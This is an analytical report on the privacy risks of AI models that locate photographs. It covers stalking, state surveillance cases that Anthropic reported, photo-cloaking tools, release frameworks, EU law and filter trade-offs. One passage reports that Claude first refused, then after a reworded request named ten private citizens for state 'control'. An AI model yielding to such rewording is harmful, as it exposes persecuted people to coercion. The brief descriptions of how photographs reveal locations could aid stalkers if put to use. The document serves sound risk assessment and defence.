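Knowing only the city may be enough to find somebody in hiding. Suppose the woman in Recife left a violent partner in São Paulo, and he knows that she has a cousin in Recife, an old friend in Porto Alegre and a sister in Manaus. If a model places her new photograph in Recife, he knows to follow the cousin. If she moved to a town with one school and one supermarket, the town's name would also be enough, because he could watch both places.

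Some people who misuse a location don't need an address. NDTV Profit, reporting on McAfee's test of open-weight models on travel photographs, describes how a scammer could send a fake bank alert about a suspicious card payment in the city the victim is visiting. A guess within 25 km is as useful for this scam as one within 25 metres.

The premise that knowing someone's city is not enough to find them is therefore reasonable for a stranger who has only one photograph. It fails for a former partner, a colleague or anyone else who already knows the person, and these people have the most obvious reasons to look for her. It is hard to say how often it fails, because there seems to be no published experiment in which people search for someone with and without knowing the city.

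### What a stalker could use instead

People could find each other from photographs before any chatbot could read an image. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 case in which a man worked out where a Japanese idol lived from selfies she had posted, and assaulted her. The case shows that an ordinary person with enough patience can do this without a model, but a model may increase the number of people who can.

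Skilled volunteers are probably the strongest alternative to a chatbot. Some people work out where strangers' photographs were taken as an online hobby, and the best are very good at it. But a volunteer may take days to reply, lose interest, or ask why someone wants to know which flat a woman's picture was taken from. A chatbot answers within minutes, and no other person has to know about the request.

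**Reverse image search** finds copies of a picture or similar ones. It works well on a hotel lobby that hundreds of guests have photographed but badly on the view from a private window. Even so, Google Lens did better than most of the 20 models in Bellingcat's June 2025 test on holiday photographs, so at that time most chatbots added little for anyone who could use Lens. Models can also use reverse image search themselves. Zhang and colleagues' GEO-Detective agent has a visual reverse search tool and chooses its strategy based on how difficult the image is.

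GeoCLIP is a specialised model trained to match photographs with GPS coordinates. It converts the picture and a long list of candidate coordinates into comparable sets of numbers, then returns the coordinates that best match the picture. It can't look up the bakery's telephone number or use a hint about where the woman works. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *GeoCloak* that such methods do worse than general vision-language models, despite needing millions of labelled images for training.

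**Commercial locators** such as GeoSeer sell the ability as a product. A stalker whom ChatGPT turns away can pay for one of these.

Open-weight models are the alternative that matters most for a developer's release decision, because anyone who has downloaded one, such as Kimi K3, can keep using it even if its maker stops offering it.

How much risk a model adds depends heavily on which of these it is compared with. On the Californian photographs in DoxBench, the best models made about three times as many close guesses as untrained people with a search engine, which is a large addition. On Anthropic's Flickr photographs, the best Claude model made only about seven more close guesses per hundred than Kimi K3. Both comparisons are legitimate, but if every developer measures its new model against those already on the market, each can truthfully report a small addition even if together they have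 made people far easier to find.

### The price of an analyst's time

Anthropic gives a reason to think that models matter even where a determined person could already find someone. In its September 2026 account of how well models find people, it argues that what protects many people from intelligence agencies is "not secrecy so much as cost". The data needed to find them is often free online, cheap to buy or already in an agency's files, but the trained analysts who search and connect that data have been expensive.

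If models take over that work, Anthropic expects that individuals and small groups could attempt investigations that used to be beyond them, and that well-funded agencies could examine data they had collected but never had the staff to read. Either change would expose more people to scrutiny.

The labour a model saves matters most to someone who wants to find many people. It matters less to a former partner, who is looking for one person in his own free time. But he may lack the skill to recognise Brazilian road markings or the idea of looking up an area code, and a model supplies both.

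Errors reduce the savings. A searcher who can't tell good guesses from bad ones has to check them all, so his real cost is:

cost per correct location = (cost of a guess + cost of checking it) / share of guesses that are right

As an invented example, suppose an investigator earns $30 an hour, spends two hours finding and checking the location of each photograph, and is right half the time. Each correct location costs $120. Suppose also that a model's guess costs $2 and is right one time in five, and that the investigator needs 15 minutes, or $7.50, to check it. Each correct location then costs $47.50. The model's guess is 30 times cheaper than the investigator's $60 of work per photograph, but with checking included, the model is only about two and a half times cheaper per correct location. The gap would widen if a model with maps and search could do the checking too.

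A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer, because it wastes time and can send the searcher to the wrong place. Claude Sonnet 5 placed the Cape Town pub in New Zealand and Opus 5 placed it in Australia, so an investigator who trusted either would have begun thousands of kilometres away. But the risk of error only deters people who care about being right. A security service that doesn't mind questioning the wrong family can act on a model's answer without checking it.

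The most serious objection is that nobody has directly measured how much a model adds to what a person can already do. Anthropic says this of its own evaluations, which compare models with one another and, loosely, with GeoGuessr players, but not people who have a model with people who don't. The DoxBench comparison has the same gap, since it compared models working alone with people working alone. A person with a model might do better than either by discarding silly guesses and adding what they already know, or they might accept a plausible wrong answer and do worse than they would have with a map.

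Researchers could measure what the model adds by giving two groups of volunteers the same photographs, taken by people who had agreed to the test. Both groups would have search engines and maps, and one would also have the model. The differences in the number of addresses found and the hours taken would show the added risk from searchers like these volunteers. Until someone does this, Anthropic's cost argument is plausible but unquantified.

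### Misuse that Anthropic found

There is better evidence that governments use models to watch people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance by a commercial vendor and by people linked to China, Iran and Mali.

Anthropic does not describe any of the surveillance cases as locating a person from a photograph.

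The closest case involved a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The operators extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to connect identities across platforms and pick out people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Anthropic says that Claude also helped them "geolocate specific individuals", but doesn't say how. They may have used photographs, although the rest of the account suggests that they worked from text.

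In another case, a client that Anthropic links to the surveillance company S2T gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. The client asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic found the operation while it was in its pilot stage. Anthropic's findings match a 2023 investigation of S2T by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which is useful because outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic reports about its own users.

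The Malian case suggests why a state may not need photographs to find people. A consultant used Claude to write the software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects calls and messages, recognises voices across SIM cards and keeps watch lists tied to geographic areas. An agency with that access has little reason to locate people inside the country from palm trees and road markings in photographs. Photographs are probably more useful for finding exiles, whose phone records it can't simply demand.

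Several cases support the cost argument. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is evidence of how much paperwork the office produced, but much weaker evidence of whether the investigations were accurate or helped find anyone.

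The expected widening of targets is less evident. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI is making surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the operations targeted communities that the same governments had long pursued, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and opponents of the Iranian regime. Lower costs could still let governments monitor less prominent members of those communities. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on people seen as threats to stability, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

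Banning the accounts had a limited effect. Klein told Sabin that Anthropic has seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards became too much trouble, and the Malian system went into use anyway, running on other models.

The lack of a photograph case is weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from those it had detected on its own service. A former partner who uploads one picture and asks where it was taken would be hard for an investigator to distinguish from a tourist. None of the surveillance cases involved the Mythos models, which were the best at locating photographs.

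### Who has the most to lose

Privacy International's February 2026 report lists threats including stalkers, authoritarian governments and companies. Privacy International wrote it with researchers from three universities, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. The report focuses on what could go wrong rather than on how often each harm happens.

The risks it names include gendered threats. UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026) lists automation, affordability, anonymity and impunity among the features of digital spaces that create the conditions for such violence. A chatbot that locates photographs is automated and cheap, and its user is anonymous to the victim, who gets no notice of the search.

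The added risk is probably greatest for people whose faces or names are known to someone dangerous but whose addresses are not, such as exiles, women who have left abusive partners and performers with obsessive fans. The added risk is small for a shopkeeper whose name and address are on his own website.

Privacy International also warns of chilling effects on free expression and assembly, which can occur even if the model is inaccurate. If people who attend small protests believe that anyone can work out where a picture was taken, some will stop posting pictures and others will stay at home.

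It adds that social media platforms might make money from locations they infer. Platforms often already know where a user is from her phone or internet connection. A model would also let them locate pictures whose coordinates she had removed, and old pictures she uploaded before she thought about privacy.

### What the ability is good for

Any assessment of the benefits should also consider what a model adds to existing methods. Privacy International names investigative journalism and robotics as beneficial uses, and Grainge and colleagues name disaster response, navigation and geography teaching.

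Journalists have other methods, and Bellingcat's investigators still want a person to check every answer. For them, a model mainly shortens the early part of the search, when the picture could be from anywhere. That is often enough. For example, an editor checking whether a picture of a flood comes from Recife or from an old storm in another country needs only the right city.

Rescuers need more precision. If residents post pictures of people on rooftops without saying where they are, the emergency services can use a guess within 25 km to work out which town to call, but a crew in a boat needs the street. Precise answers may do the most good in this case, although a person who can post a picture can often send a location from the same phone.

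A blind person's phone can usually locate her more accurately than a model could from a photograph. She needs a model to read signs and describe buildings, so that she can tell, for example, that the door in front of her belongs to the pharmacy. A model that declined to name locations but still read signs aloud would keep most of its value for her. But a stalker could also use it to read a bakery's awning in a photograph, then look up the number to find the location.

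### Editing photographs before posting them

Several teams have built tools that change a photograph so that models misjudge its location. In Wu and colleagues' system, one AI agent lists the clues in a picture and guesses the location, while another edits signs and similar details until the guess is wrong. Across pictures from 108 countries, excluding those dominated by famous landmarks, the edits cut the share that models placed in the right city from 41.2 to 9.9 per cent. When set to hide even the country, the system took a median of 8.3 minutes and cost a median of $0.32 per image.

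In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe another system of that name and show why cropping out one sign may not work. A model placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, mainly from its Tiffany and Gucci shopfronts, and gave the same answer after the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront. When they instead added a plausible sign for a plaza named after José Martí, the model answered Coral Gables, Florida. On DoxBench, their edits reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 32 to 9 per cent for the city and from 13 to 3 per cent for the street. It still named the right state 61 per cent of the time.

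Wang and colleagues make subtler changes. They rebuild each picture with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and adjust the picture's internal representation during the process. They use GeoCLIP to find which adjustments disturb the geographic signal. Five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, placed fewer than 5 per cent of the altered pictures within a kilometre of where they were taken. For users who also want to hide the region or country, Wang and colleagues replace visible clues with other textures or objects, which reduced the models' accuracy to zero for the region and 20 per cent for the country.

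These are large reductions for a single picture, but an album is harder to protect. If each edited picture still has a 9.9 per cent chance of revealing the city, and the chances are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one picture in ten will reveal it. Adding false signs will also mislead a reporter who later tries to verify the picture, and may send a stalker to somebody else's neighbourhood.

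All these tools have to be used before the photograph goes online. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker never sees the original. A woman can replace or delete the unedited pictures on her account, but not the copies her former partner has already saved.

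## Using the results to decide on release

Before releasing a new model, the company that makes it can test how precisely the model locates photographs and use the result to decide whether to delay it, restrict it, add safeguards or release it as planned. Editing photographs before posting them, by contrast, leaves the work to the people who might be found.

OpenAI already makes decisions of this kind about hacking. In 2026 it concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* states that this put the model at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August, while still assessing the model, OpenAI paused a significant number of research projects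 involving Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard.

Location tests have had much less effect. The clearest case of a developer holding something back because of this ability is still PIGEON, a model built only to locate photographs.

### The release of o3

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both models can crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while they reason about it, and within a day people were using o3 to locate photographs for fun. TechSpot describes users uploading pictures ranging from restaurant menus to selfies and telling the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr.

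TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) reported on 17 April that ChatGPT seemed to have few safeguards against this, and that OpenAI did not address the issue in its safety report for the two models. OpenAI had described a location test for GPT-4V but gave no score. If TechCrunch is right, the company published less about location for a model that was better at locating photographs.

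A few hours later, OpenAI told TechCrunch in a statement that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful for accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". It also said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse of its privacy policies.

The statement leaves open whether the place where someone took a photograph counts as private information. OpenAI presented locating places as a benefit and naming people as a risk, much as it had with GPT-4V. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reports Vox writer Kelsey Piper's objection that a stalker could get everything he needs from a photograph without the model sharing anything "private or sensitive". In her example, o3 correctly located a beach from a picture that showed only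 sand, waves and a cloudy sky.

ChatGPT seems to have treated such questions as harmless. In PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, a writer uploaded eight photographs by the site's staff, and ChatGPT offered a location for each. PetaPixel counted five answers as correct. It marked one in Prague as wrong because the true spot was 12 minutes' walk away, but an answer that close could still help a stalker. The picture most like the view from the flat in Recife showed snow falling on blocks of flats. ChatGPT correctly named Istanbul, but when the writer asked for the exact area, it confidently gave the wrong district.

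GPT-4o already had most of this ability. According to TechSpot, TechCrunch found that GPT-4o gave the same answers as o3 more often than not, and was faster. In one exception, o3 recognised a purple rhino head on the wall of a bar in Williamsburg, while GPT-4o guessed a pub in the UK. OpenAI could therefore probably have found most of the ability a year earlier by testing GPT-4o on the same pictures.

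### What can hold back a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules on which abilities can delay a launch. Its second version is dated 15 April 2025, the day before the release of o3. The framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for each in advance. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards even during development.

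Five further "Research Categories" cover abilities that OpenAI wants to study more, including help with nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. Neither group of categories includes privacy.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how well image geolocation would meet each one.

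| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | Image geolocation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Possible, for example if a state hunts a persecuted minority |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Distance is easy to measure but tracks harm only loosely |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Doubtful |
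| Net new | Not achievable at that scale, at that cost or by that person with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Partly met, since skilled people could already do it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Often met for the individual victim |

Geolocation falls short of the framework's criteria mainly on severity. OpenAI says it set the severity bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. The company can therefore still train a model to decline location requests, but the framework never requires it to delay release because of a geolocation score, however high.

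In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets newer laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Fifty is far fewer than "thousands", but the single-incident requirement excludes almost all stalking, because a stalker usually looks for one person.

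Privacy risks could be treated the way OpenAI treats harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing before release. Its framework can therefore include a risk even if no test score for that risk would block a launch.

These categories may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023.

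### Should privacy be a category?

One argument for adding privacy is that individual harms add up. Suppose attackers use a popular chatbot to locate 1,000 photographs a day, or 365,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of these searches led to a death or grave injury, there would be 365 victims a year, and the total would pass 1,000 in the third year. At a rate of one in 100,000, there would be fewer than four a year. Nobody knows the real rate, and a fair count would exclude victims whom the attackers would have found anyway. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework does not require all the victims to be harmed in one event, so a large enough total could in principle qualify.

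The harm is also hard to undo. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but a woman whose former partner has learned her address may have to move. She probably won't know that he asked a chatbot, so she can't act in time. Even if OpenAI corrects the model the next day, the correction won't help her. This is a good reason to test before release and not rely only on monitoring afterwards.

However, a framework for mass-casualty risks could lose its focus if developers added every serious harm to it. Fraud and harassment also ruin lives, so a similar argument would justify including them. Delaying a model would also deprive people of its other uses, including people who never ask about a location. In the meantime, a stalker could use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

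OpenAI's "net new" criterion partly addresses the point about alternatives, because it compares models with the tools of 2021, before anyone could question a chatbot about a picture. By that measure, today's models have greatly increased what unskilled people can do, even if each new model adds little to the last.

A separate, lower tier would probably suit privacy best. The developer would publish a threshold for how well a model can locate photographs, and a model that crossed it would need safeguards specific to location before launch. The developer would delay the whole model only if those safeguards failed. This would leave the threshold for mass-casualty risks unchanged, while ensuring that a high location score still affected the release.

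### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm. Its definition includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. It would therefore be hard for a developer to argue that image geolocation has the wrong kind of effects to count, though the developer could still argue that the effects are too small.

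The code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess the four risks in OpenAI's governance framework. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have so much discretion over what to include that a developer could follow the code carefully without ever measuring how well its model locates homes.

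The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies more directly. It covers any information about an identifiable person, explicitly including location data. When a model works out where an identified person took a photograph, it produces new personal data about them. If the picture shows them at a protest, the result may also reveal their political opinions, which the law protects more strictly.

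Under the GDPR, a company that decides how and why to process such data needs a legal basis. It must build data protection into its product, and must assess the impact beforehand if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This assessment is the nearest thing in EU law to a privacy test before release, and a measured location score would be an obvious part of it. But the GDPR sets no limit on geographic precision and does not require the company to publish the assessment.

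Responsibility is harder to assign once other people use the model. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably covers a tourist who asks about a friend's holiday picture but does not cover the company that provides the chatbot. If a business builds a location service on a developer's model, the business will usually have the main duties under the GDPR. Someone who uses an open-weight model to find a person's home may have no contact with its developer.

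Privacy International sees gaps in accountability here and wants harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance. It also lists model release among the sources of privacy risk. A common method of assessment would be useful even without new law. OpenAI described GPT-4V's precision in one sentence about cities, while Anthropic gave the share of Flickr photographs located to within a kilometre, so nobody can compare their results.

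### Anthropic's new classifiers

Anthropic's September 2026 figures are much more informative than OpenAI's sentence, but Anthropic published them when the models were already in use. Its conclusion refers to what "models available today" can do. Anthropic may have had some of the results earlier, but it does not report that they changed any release. It says only that the development of such capabilities may affect how developers should train, safeguard and release models.

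Anthropic's immediate response was to add classifiers, separate programs that examine requests to a model and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic is inconsistent about what the new ones cover. In its opening summary, it mentions surveillance and weapons development together, then says it has introduced classifiers "to block such misuse". In its conclusion, it describes only classifiers for requests related to weapons development. It is therefore unclear whether the new classifiers cover a stalker's request for Claude to locate a photograph.

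Anthropic admits that the weapons classifiers will be imperfect, because the same engineering has peaceful uses, but thinks introducing and improving them is better than doing nothing. The same argument applies to classifiers for location requests, although misuse is harder to detect there, because a question about a street is far more ordinary than a request for code that steers a drone into a moving car.

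### Between release and refusal

A developer can make answers coarser, so that the model names a landmark but gives only the city for an ordinary street. This keeps most of the value for tourists and would slow down a stranger, but not a former partner who needs only the city. The model would also have to withhold clues such as the telephone number on the bakery's awning.

Limits on images of people are easy to apply because software can detect faces, but they would not cover the view from the flat in Recife. A classifier could use more of the context, such as a residential street together with a question about where "she" lives, but it would still have to guess the user's intent.

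Account monitoring can reveal suspicious patterns that a single request does not. An account that submits forty pictures of the same woman's surroundings deserves a closer look, even though one picture of a balcony would be unremarkable. Monitoring can also catch misuse that doesn't involve questions about location. Sabin reports that Iranian operators used Claude to build a malicious Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks. A filter on questions about photographs would have missed this, because the request was for software.

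Monitoring itself reduces users' privacy, since the company must keep and examine their conversations. It also works badly when the person misusing an account isn't its owner, because closing the account punishes the victim. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

With staged access, a developer gives a new ability to a small group first, as OpenAI did when blind users tested GPT-4V. The developer could also reserve exact locations for users it has checked, such as newsrooms and rescue services. But deciding whom to trust is difficult. A state security service could easily prove its identity, and the consultant who used Claude to build Mali's surveillance system was working for the national authorities.

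All these measures depend on the developer running the model. If the developer releases the weights, other people can run the model without classifiers or monitoring and train away many of its refusals. Withholding the weights avoids this but has a drawback for privacy too. A blind woman might prefer a model on her own computer to one that requires her to send pictures of her home to a company. Anthropic calls for urgent research into safeguards that would work for open-weight models.

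### A filter in numbers

Suppose users send a chatbot a million location requests a day, of which 0.5 per cent, or 5,000, are malicious. The model places 20 per cent of photographs within a kilometre, so without a filter 1,000 of the malicious requests succeed. The developer adds a filter that blocks 90 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of honest ones. Successful malicious requests fall to 100, but the filter also blocks 49,750 honest requests. All these numbers are invented, as are the looser and stricter filters in the table.

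| Filter | Bad requests caught | Honest requests blocked | Successful bad requests a day | Honest refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Loose | 60% | 1% | 400 | 9,950 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 100 | 49,750 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 10 | 199,000 |

The loose filter refuses about 17 honest requests for every bad success it prevents. The middle filter prevents 300 more bad successes than the loose one, but refuses about 133 more honest requests for each. The strict filter prevents another 90, refusing about 1,660 more honest requests for each. Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on what a bad success leads to. Most people would accept the strict filter if one in ten bad successes ended in an assault, but they might prefer the loose one if nearly all came from nosy acquaintances.

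Even with the middle filter, only 8.3 per cent of blocked requests are ill-intended, because honest users far outnumber ill-intended ones. A developer that suspended accounts after one blocked request would therefore mostly suspend honest people. Repeated blocks are much stronger evidence. If 0.5 per cent of users are ill-intended and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that a user means harm rises to 62 per cent after two blocked requests in a row and 97 per cent after three. In practice the mistakes would not be independent. For example, an estate agent who photographs houses all day might trigger the filter every time.

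Repeated attempts also make the filter less effective. If every ill-intended user tried five wordings and the filter judged each one independently, about 41 per cent of them would get at least one request through. The developer could then expect about 410 bad successes a day instead of 100. This is a strong reason to combine the filter with account monitoring, so that a user's fifth attempt is treated as more suspicious than the first.

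The developer could also give blocked users the city instead of refusing. If four in five honest users wanted only the city, the number who lost something useful would fall from 49,750 to 9,950. But ill-intended users would get the city too, which would put people hiding from someone who knows them at greater risk.

### A procedure for the decision

The developer should set the threshold before it sees the results, because a company about to launch a product has an incentive to judge the model's score acceptable. It might decide, for example, to add location safeguards if the model can locate at least 10 per cent of private photographs of homes to within a kilometre. The 10 per cent figure is arbitrary, but setting it in advance would commit the company to acting if the model reached it.

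The developer should also decide how to treat uncertainty. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Suppose a model places 5 of 100 homes within a kilometre. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 11 per cent, so the developer can't rule out a true rate above 10 per cent and should add the safeguards. With 50 successes in 1,000 photographs, the interval reaches only about 6.5 per cent and the model passes, so this rule gives the developer a reason to run a large test.

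Testers then need to find the most the model can do. They should give it search and maps, allow several attempts, use a version that does not refuse, and supply a few facts an acquaintance would know. OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what people may later achieve, and this is a sensible way to treat location tests too.

The most thorough test can itself intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be cautious about whether and how to repeat its tweet test with fewer restrictions. Such a test would be much easier to justify if the people being searched for had volunteered.

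The result needs two baselines. A comparison with people using the search tools of 2021 would show how much models in general have changed the risk, and a comparison with the best open-weight model would show how much this release adds. If the first difference is large and the second small, delaying the launch would achieve little, but safeguards would still reduce misuse of the developer's own service.

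A decision to release should also state the conditions under which it expires. OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk under its governance framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For GPT-4V, it could have recorded that in September 2023 the model, without search, mostly located photographs no more precisely than the city. Adding web search, letting the model enlarge pictures or replacing it with a stronger one would then each have required a new test. If a search tool raised the share of photographs located to within a kilometre from 20 to 40 per cent, the middle filter above would let through 200 successful bad requests a day instead of 100.

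Finally, the developer should publish the score with the launch, along with the kind of photographs, the tools, the number of attempts and the refusal rate. A few stalkers might learn from it which model to use, but the developer can leave out the prompts and methods that worked best. Keeping the score secret would protect very little, since users were showing each other what o3 could do within a day of its release.
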